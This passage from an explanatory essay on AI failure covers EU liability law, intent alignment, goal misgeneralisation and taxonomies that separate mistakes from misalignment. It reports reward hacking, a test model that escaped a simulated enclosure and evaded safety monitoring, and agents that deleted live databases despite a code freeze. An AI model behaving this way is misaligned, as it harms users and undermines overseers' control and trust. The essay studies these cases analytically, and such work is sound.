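The European Union has just extended this regime to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closes this gap.

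Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court looks at what the public at large may expect, and takes account of foreseeable misuse, other products connected to this one, and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A long list of warnings doesn't protect the manufacturer if the product is otherwise unsafe.

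Suppose the speed-sign camera reads a snow-covered 30 as an 80 and the car hits a pedestrian. The makers might show the court their test records for ten million signs and a sincere safety policy. This evidence could defeat a negligence claim, but it would be irrelevant under the directive if the public could expect a camera that controls a car's speed to cope with snow.

Makers can escape liability by proving that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Individual EU countries may remove this defence, within limits. The test is whether the defect was discoverable at all, so a maker who looked carefully and missed a discoverable defect is still liable. The defence would fail for a defect involving snow, because that could have been discovered.

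People harmed by AI systems may struggle to prove that a product was defective, so the European Parliament and Council made this easier. A court presumes a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. For high-risk AI systems, the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act could be such a safety requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely. The maker can contest each of these presumptions.

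The directive covers unsafe products but leaves out many that merely work badly. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, so Moffatt's overpriced tickets would not qualify. Neither would the reservation records that PocketOS lost, since the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, makes clients bear the losses its agent causes.

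The European Commission proposed a second, broader law, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which would have covered fault-based claims by any type of victim for any type of damage. The Commission reasoned that AI systems are so complex and opaque that victims could find it too expensive to prove who was at fault and how that fault had led to the damage. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, according to the European Parliament's summary, but courts could then have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

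The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. It had announced before May that it would probably do so, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason, "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. In May, a committee of the Parliament called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that EU lawmakers were split over whether to revive such rules. For now, a European who loses only money through an AI system's error has to rely on contract or on national rules about fault, and may have to prove what happened inside the company.

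### Evidence of care and evidence of performance

The critic is right that meaning well includes diligence. Builders who could have run an obviously necessary test and chose not to did not fully mean well, and their good purpose should not excuse them. But the system's actual performance is still separate from their intentions, because it also depends on knowledge and luck.

In practice, the separation matters most when someone has to check a system. An inspector can judge whether an organisation took care by examining its test plans, its budgets, and what managers did when an engineer raised a concern. But Epic had validation figures for its sepsis model, and these might well have satisfied an inspector. The model's weaknesses became clear when outside researchers measured its performance.

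Performance figures also don't show a system's purpose. A face recognition system that finds a masked demonstrator in a crowd could find a missing child there with the same accuracy. An inspector would have to see the list of faces its owners have loaded to learn which of the two they are looking for.

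## Does an AI system that has good aims still need to be robust?

The intentions discussed so far belonged to people. An AI system can also have aims in a limited sense, as a car's route planner aims at the quickest trip. A system with good aims still needs to be robust, because it can be bad at achieving them. For example, a system that aims at patients' health may still fail to avoid what harms them. Its aims may also depend on how well its builders did their work.

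### Two ways of dividing the problem

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two ways an attempt to build a beneficial AI could fail. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders are trying to build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if they succeeded.

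Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, sincerely expecting it to make people happy. The AI might carry out the plan perfectly and leave everyone worse off. He argued that the programmer had built in the means, communism, instead of the end, happiness, so the AI could not change course when it learned what communism does to people. He admitted that the line between philosophical and technical failure is thin, and he blamed this philosophical failure on a lack of technical knowledge.

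Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines could then have happiness, as recognised in this way, as their basic value. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley as a smiling face. If it did, a sufficiently powerful AI might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Its builders would have had no warning, because while it was weak the AI could only produce smiles by pleasing people.

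Responding to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face, although even simple networks can learn the difference. The objection would be good if the AI were confused about faces, but an AI might know exactly what its builders meant and still pursue what they built it to pursue. As Yudkowsky put it, programmers do not hand the AI its code to check for mistakes, because "the code is the AI." Today's language models are usually good at working out what people mean, which supports Hibbard's point about recognition, but making a system's aims follow that understanding is a separate engineering problem.

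Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes what an AI system is trying to do from how well it does it. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make this assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

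Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant is trying to do what the operator wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

Christiano deliberately left competence out of his definition of alignment. He wanted a name for the part of the problem he considered most urgent, and he thought a broader definition would include many less urgent problems that probably need quite different techniques. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment".

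On this definition, an AI system with good aims still needs to be robust, because an aligned assistant can poison its operator by accident. The definition also doesn't match Yudkowsky's division. Yudkowsky counts an AI that fills the galaxy with smileys as a technical failure, because its builders lacked the skill to make it do what they meant. For Christiano the same AI is misaligned, and so would be the speed-sign camera that learned to minimise complaints.

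### Objections to leaving competence out

Other researchers raised two main objections in the discussion of Christiano's post. One was that nobody can say where a mistake about the operator's wishes becomes a different aim. For example, a system might work out what people want by watching what they do. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer preferences that nobody has and pursue them. It is hard to say whether such a system has good aims but is mistaken, or is misaligned.

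Christiano conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise" and that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI. Correcting the system and seeing what it does next can still settle some cases. An assistant that bought apples by mistake will buy oranges once the operator explains, whereas one that wanted apples all along will look for a way to keep buying them. This check is less useful when the first mistake is irreversible.

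The other objection was that Christiano's definition makes some urgent problems sound as if they can wait, because it treats them as problems of competence. A powerful AI that sincerely wanted to help could still cause a disaster by giving people new abilities faster than their judgement could adapt, or by persuading them of a mistaken moral argument. Christiano's defenders replied that a well-motivated AI would realize it should help people understand their own values, and should avoid large, irreversible actions until they do. The critics answered that an AI cannot tell which actions are large and irreversible in the relevant sense without already knowing what people value.

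The defenders' reply works well for obvious cases. Almost anyone, whatever their values, would count deleting a company's only database as irreversible, and a well-motivated agent could learn to ask first. The reply is much weaker for gradual changes to what people want, because such a change may also alter their opinion of whether it was harmful.

### Losing the skill or keeping it

When conditions change, an AI system may lose its skill and do nothing useful, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, and the classic demonstration is an experiment with a simple video game.

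In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generated a wide variety of levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

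The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agent had apparently learned the easier one.

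The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether a system has lost a skill or has the wrong goal. They compared two explanations of the path the system takes in new conditions. It may be an agent heading for some goal, or a "device" that follows a fixed rule regardless of where the rule leads.

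p(path | agent) = sum, over all possible goals, of p(path | goal) × prior probability of that goal

p(path | device) = sum, over all possible rules, of p(path | rule) × prior probability of that rule

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the explanation that it is an agent pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, a program that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a program that had memorised one route and got lost when it started from a different square. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in environments more complex than a grid, so nobody can run it on a chatbot.

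The remedy in CoinRun was more varied training. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that agents that had seen the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training could later find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method, in which an agent kept learning on the new levels without any information about reward and generalised to the correct goal. This method requires access to the new conditions, which builders may not have before release.

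These remedies take little work if the builders know which two things to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was consistent with its training, where the target had always been both yellow and a line. Only the builders could say whether they had meant the colour or the shape, and they would have had to think of that question before they could separate the two in training.

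### What happens in language models

Clear examples are harder to find in language models, where there is no coin to move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one possible case. In February 2026 the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that did not. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version.

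This resembles CoinRun in that behaviour learned in one part of training carried over to situations where it had no purpose. It is weaker evidence of a wrong goal, though, because a system that aimed at a reviewer's approval would seek it in various ways. Stray notes could equally be a habit, which is closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a device.

Anthropic saw a different fault in the same run. It had set up a reward to encourage honesty, and the model kept earning it by adding excessive disclaimers. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly in the new levels, so a builder who watches the scores might notice goal misgeneralisation once conditions change. Reward hacking is harder to notice this way because it makes the scores look good.

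### Good aims that hold only some of the time

An AI system needs some robustness to count as having good aims. In the thin sense used here, a system has an aim if it tends towards the same outcome across many circumstances. Suppose an assistant is honest and helpful in every conversation its makers try, but an unusual kind of document makes it start working against its user. It would be odd to say that this assistant has good aims and merely lacks robustness, because if a change of input can overturn an aim, the assistant never fully had it.

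Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, distinguishes "context-dependent" misalignment from pervasive misalignment. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Testing can easily miss a rare trigger, just as it can miss a rare fault in the speed-sign camera. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a trigger that overturns the assistant's aims, a test of 10,000 conversations will probably find nothing. At two million conversations a day, the assistant would still act against about 20 users daily. The low average rate would be no protection against an attacker who discovered the trigger, because they could cause the failure at will.

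### How poor engineering can produce bad aims

Builders can also cause bad aims by making mistakes in the training itself. Recent language models do much of their training in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Suppose a model has to repair a program until it passes a set of checks, but no correct program can pass one of them. The model can then score only by tampering with the checks, so training will strengthen tampering even though everyone involved wanted an honest programmer.

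By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its review system could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were repaired. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

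The company later tested how much such flaws matter, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited during training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then tested the model in scenarios where a second language model simulated the computer systems, so nothing real could be damaged.

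The trained model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated infrastructure inside and outside the company. It would tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

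The comparison with the earlier version of the model is the most useful part, because the two differ mainly in the extra training. It is good evidence that exploitable tasks can make a model willing to do harm for a high score, but much weaker evidence about ordinary products. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic flagged about a tenth of its production mix, and for a range of faults. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that its spring clean-up worked, and it says that cheating in training is not the only cause of alignment problems.

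The result complicates the separation of robustness from good aims. The people who built the faulty environments presumably meant well but lacked the skill to write tasks that could not be cheated, and in the experiment this kind of defect produced a system with bad aims. A company that treats quality control as a performance issue and leaves aims to a separate alignment team could miss how quality control affects the system's aims.

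### When every agent behaves well

Nancy Leveson argued from the Mars Polar Lander that a system can be unsafe even when each part does its job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated no one unnecessarily. The agents could not meet both targets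 and had to decide whether to compromise on safety or on cost.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

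Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and less likely to fix dangers they noticed outside their own part. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

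The researchers used a language model to label these behaviours in the transcripts, and they gave it each run's final result beforehand. They required a quotation to support every label, but the result could still have biased the labels. The explanation also fits the news task less well, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there in only one model.

The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams themselves. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to 32 percentage points above the ordinary team's, a slightly larger gain than using a single agent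 gave.

No agent needed bad aims for the teams to do worse. Operators often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, and an agent that went beyond its task deleted PocketOS's database. The successful remedy let one agent change any file in the project, which brings back some of that danger. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

### Safe because it is weak

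A system can also do little harm even though its aims are in doubt. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

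The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. The review did not find that the models had bad aims, but it gives a reason for reassurance that will disappear as the models improve.

As AI systems become more capable, they should make fewer ordinary mistakes on any given task. The total harm from mistakes may still rise, because people give more capable systems more important work. If a system's error rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000, but each error does 50 times as much damage, the expected harm per task is five times higher.

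Greater ability makes a wrong aim more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. A game-playing agent that had only memorised its moves would have fallen into the first unfamiliar pit before reaching the wrong end of the level. They also argue that incompetent systems can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This understates how serious accidents can be when a system drives a car or runs a power station, but incompetence does limit what a system with a bad aim can do, and skill removes that limit.

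Greater capability makes a well-meaning assistant safer at a fixed task but a badly motivated one more dangerous, which supports Christiano's decision to treat motives as the urgent part of the problem. This argument is not conclusive for teams, where Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability. Nor is it conclusive when an unusual input can overturn a system's aims, because whoever finds that input gains control of a more capable system.

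Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

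## How are AI failures sorted into mistakes and bad intent?

Researchers, companies and governments have published many schemes for classifying AI failures. Most separate accidents from intended harm, but they differ over whose intentions count, so the same event can get different labels.

Sorting failures into mistakes and bad intent is older than modern AI. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces a list of computer risks that Neumann drew up in 1994. The list includes mistakes in stating what a system should do, design flaws, wiring faults, operators' slips and wilful misuse. Of these, only wilful misuse involves bad intent, and the intent is a person's. Newer schemes also have to cover systems that may have aims of their own.

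### What the AI system knew

The most detailed treatment of a system's own intent comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and they distinguish four areas of risk:

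- **Misuse:** a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- **Mistakes:** a short run of the AI system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" which the developer did not intend.
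- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line. This is a mistake if the agent did not know that the line needed maintenance, and misalignment if it knew and overloaded the line anyway.

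It is hard to say what a language model knows, so Shah and colleagues define knowledge through the reasons for the harm. A system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words.

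An AI failure has an extrinsic reason when the cause lies in the AI's surroundings. For example, a chatbot might make a joke about death that would usually be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't said so. This is a mistake because the harm depends on the funeral, which the chatbot didn't know about.

Under this definition, misalignment includes much more than scheming against people. One of the paper's examples is software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups because part of the model evaluates applicants differently depending on their group. Few people would say such software has bad intentions.

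### Why DeepMind sets mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle them. People build defences against deliberate harm where they expect attackers, and these defences should also stop accidents. In settings such as heavy industry, where accidents are the main worry, engineers already take precautions such as testing. These practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they should work about as well on AI mistakes. Severe harm from mistakes is therefore significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, which involve an adversary.

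They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing new science might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and military competition might push people to deploy AI despite the risks. They recommend making systems more capable to reduce mistakes in general. Where the stakes are higher, developers can keep AI out of the most dangerous situations, pass its actions through a separate safety check, or release it in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do.

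The argument is fairly convincing about severe harm, because the threshold is so high that none of the accidents described earlier comes near it. The researchers acknowledge that this high threshold partly explains the good record with human mistakes. It also means the argument is no guide to how much ordinary harm mistakes cause.

It also depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering, and they often don't, as with Epic's sepsis model and Replit's coding agent.

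Human mistakes are also an imperfect guide to AI mistakes because a hundred copies of one model might overlook the same warning on the same afternoon, while engineers at a hundred power companies are unlikely to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

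### Attackers, malfunctions and systems that don't work

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint work by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, classifies a failure as intentional if an active adversary is trying to subvert the system. In seven of the eleven kinds of attack it lists, the attacker does not violate the usual technical limits on access. For example, someone can mislead a self-driving car by putting a sticker on a road sign, without breaking into the car's software.

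In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The six kinds include distribution shift, incomplete testing, and reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat its score. Shah and colleagues would instead call reward hacking misalignment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Malfunctions include reliability problems, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The report treats misalignment as a factor that makes loss of control more likely. In this scheme, an AI system that pursues bad aims is malfunctioning, like one that writes faulty code, and only people can be malicious. The boundary is not strict, because the report's discussion of loss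 of control includes people who deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led project, classifies risks from existing frameworks by responsible entity, intent and timing. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which 1,480 had enough detail to classify. The frameworks attribute 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, while the remaining 21 per cent arise from the interaction of the two or have no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent, and the rest are unclear. Sixty-two per cent of risks occur after deployment, 13 per cent occur before it, and 25 per cent span both periods or have no stated time.

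These are shares of the risks that writers have listed, not of accidents that have happened, so a hospital can't use the even split on intent to judge whether its next AI failure is likely to be deliberate.

Slattery and colleagues define a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if nobody wants the harm. By this definition, a factory owner who expects the factory to poison a river and runs it anyway causes intentional harm, even if the owner regrets it. Their repository also sorts risks by subject, and lists "lack of capability or robustness" separately from AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones.

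Raji and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers give this too little attention. In their view, researchers working on "ethical" or value-aligned AI often skip the question of whether a system functions or provides any benefit. For example, a hospital could spend a year debating whether a sepsis model treats all groups of patients fairly while the model misses two thirds of the cases in every group.

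Their taxonomy covers impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, such as overstated claims about a product. Bad intent plays little part in it, apart from sellers who falsify what their product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced this taxonomy in its chapter on malfunctions and suggested that products based on general-purpose AI may be no different from other products in this respect.

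### Two failures under five schemes

The table applies each scheme to Epic's first sepsis model, which missed most cases at Michigan Medicine, and to the Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze. Raji and colleagues labeled the sepsis model themselves. The other labels come from applying each scheme's published definitions to the known facts.

| Scheme | What decides the label | Epic's sepsis model | Replit's deletion |
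|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Who the adversary is and what the system knew | Mistake on the short definition, partly misalignment on the longer one | Misalignment if the agent knew it was harming live data against instructions, otherwise a mistake |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing | Human or AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI or human–AI interaction, intent unclear, after deployment |
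| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Whether there is an attacker | Unintentional: incomplete testing and distribution shift | Unintentional: closest to a side effect |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | Malfunction: reliability, by analogy | Malfunction: reliability |
| Raji and colleagues | Whether and why the system does not work | Engineering failure: implementation | Engineering failure: missing safety features |

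The sepsis model's errors fall into two of Shah and colleagues' categories because they had several sources. Errors caused by the poor labels Epic trained it on are misalignment under the longer definition, because poor labels count as an intrinsic reason. This holds even though nothing suggests that the model knew, in the everyday sense, that its scores would mislead anyone. Errors that arose because COVID-19 changed the patient population are mistakes, because their cause was outside the system.

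It is also unclear whether Slattery and colleagues' scheme would attribute the failure to humans or to AI. Epic's developers chose the labels and hospitals skipped their own checks, but the misleading scores came from the model. The case is simple under Siva Kumar and colleagues' scheme, because nobody attacked the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies only by analogy, because it covers general-purpose AI and the sepsis model has a single purpose. Raji and colleagues classify the case as an implementation failure because Epic had not tested the model enough before deployment.

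The Replit deletion is harder to label because the agent took an action. The agent had been told about the freeze, but whether it recognised the database as live is unknown. It presumably expected a deletion command to delete something, but it may not have expected to destroy real business records. Under Slattery and colleagues' definition, the deletion is therefore intentional or unintentional depending on which outcome the coder considers.

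The closest category in Siva Kumar and colleagues' work is side effects, in which a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing a goal, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Raji and colleagues would call the lack of a technical control to enforce the freeze a missing safety feature.

The labels are clearest when they depend on facts an outsider can check, such as whether there was an attacker or whether the system was already in use. They are uncertain when they depend on what the system knew or expected.

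### Whose intent, and which cause?

Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes relative to the developer's intent, which leaves no obvious category for harm that the developer intends. If a police force builds its own face recognition system to arrest peaceful demonstrators, neither the users nor the system acts against the developer's intent.

The Microsoft scheme gives an even stranger result, because it treats demonstrators who wear masks to defeat the cameras as the adversaries. A missed face is therefore an "intentional failure", while a successful arrest is not a failure. Slattery and colleagues' coding handles this case best, because it classes the harm as caused by humans, intentional and occurring after deployment.

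Many failures have more than one cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them acts against its user. The attacker has bad intent, but the agent is also fragile, and its owner may have given it too much access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses these attacks in its section on reliability and also refers readers to its section on cyberattacks.

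Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, avoid choosing a single cause. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain that can run from company policy to a pilot's slip. Their chain for AI agents has three kinds of link:

- System factors come from design and training, such as poor filtering of what the agent reads.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a malicious web page or excessive access to tools.
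- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

In the Replit case, the agent's access to live data was a contextual factor, and its handling of the code freeze may have been a cognitive error. The two problems may need different fixes.

Even who acted is often debatable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports of agent failures, attacks and demonstrations. It records whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output on which a person acted, and flags this label as debatable in 113 records, or 23 per cent. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check cannot show whether two people working separately would agree. Slattery and colleagues have not tested their scheme with outside coders either.

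### What did the model know?

Public records of the Replit deletion contain little evidence of what the agent knew. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the event from public reporting in four steps: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, the deletion command and the resulting loss. It marks the reasoning as opaque because the public record does not include it.

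The agent's later explanation does not fill this gap. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which covers how insurers could reconstruct such losses, recommends relying on logs, backups and database state instead. But AI Investigations, a practitioner's website about investigating AI incidents, lists no published investigation of the deletion.

Better records would not solve the problem of definition. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of a mistake is an AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it mistook a joke for serious advice. Suppose a probe later showed that the model could internally distinguish jokes from advice. The reason for the error might then be intrinsic, in which case the suggestion would count as misalignment on the longer definition, even though the advice, the harm and the developer's wishes were the same.

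### Remedies and blame

Whether people label a failure a mistake or misalignment affects how they respond. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend better oversight during training, plus monitoring and access limits that treat the model as an untrusted insider. A company that labeled the same failure a mistake might just wait for a more capable model.

Regulators could be misled in a similar way. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might use training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI actions. A regulator that attributed the sepsis model's errors to AI might write a standard for the model's scores and overlook the hospitals that skipped a local trial.

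The label given to an AI failure influences who gets blamed. Saying that an agent "went rogue" draws attention away from the company that let it reach live data. Calling the event a mistake can suggest that nobody was at fault, even though a person's careless decision may have caused it. Companies therefore have an interest in which description people adopt.

Defenders of these schemes reply that the categories exist to help people choose remedies, not to assign guilt. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover every risk. They grouped risks that similar measures can address, and for a case that falls into more than one area, they recommend measures from each.

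*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a true taxonomy to discover. It sorts failures by whether the repair belongs in the software around the agents, in one agent's role or in the agents' knowledge of the task. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy that cannot guide repairs has no operational value, even if its labels are correct. The Microsoft scheme has had practical effects. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the company's engineers must now identify the threats to a machine learning system before they deploy it.

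This reply is persuasive when something needs fixing quickly. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS deletions with one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. An agent moving infrastructure there relied on an out-of-date record of the existing systems and deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The hosting company recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, a safeguard the agent could not reach saved the data, and an engineer can add one without knowing whether the agent made a mistake or had bad intent.

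The reply is less convincing when the categories are used to set priorities. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because they consider misalignment more dangerous, but that comparison depends on where they draw the boundary between the two. Under their longer definition, many errors that come from faulty training count as misalignment rather than mistakes.

The label also matters when a company decides whether to keep using a model. If Replit's agent mistook the live database for a test copy, clearer database names might have prevented the deletion. If it recognised the live data and ignored the freeze, the same model might ignore instructions in other products, including some without backups.

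## Can the two kinds of failure be told apart by measurement?

The public record doesn't show whether Replit's agent mistook the live database for a test copy or ignored the freeze. Researchers with access to a model can collect another kind of evidence by giving it the same task many times. If the model fails the same way every time, it might be pursuing a goal. That explanation is less plausible if it fails differently each time.

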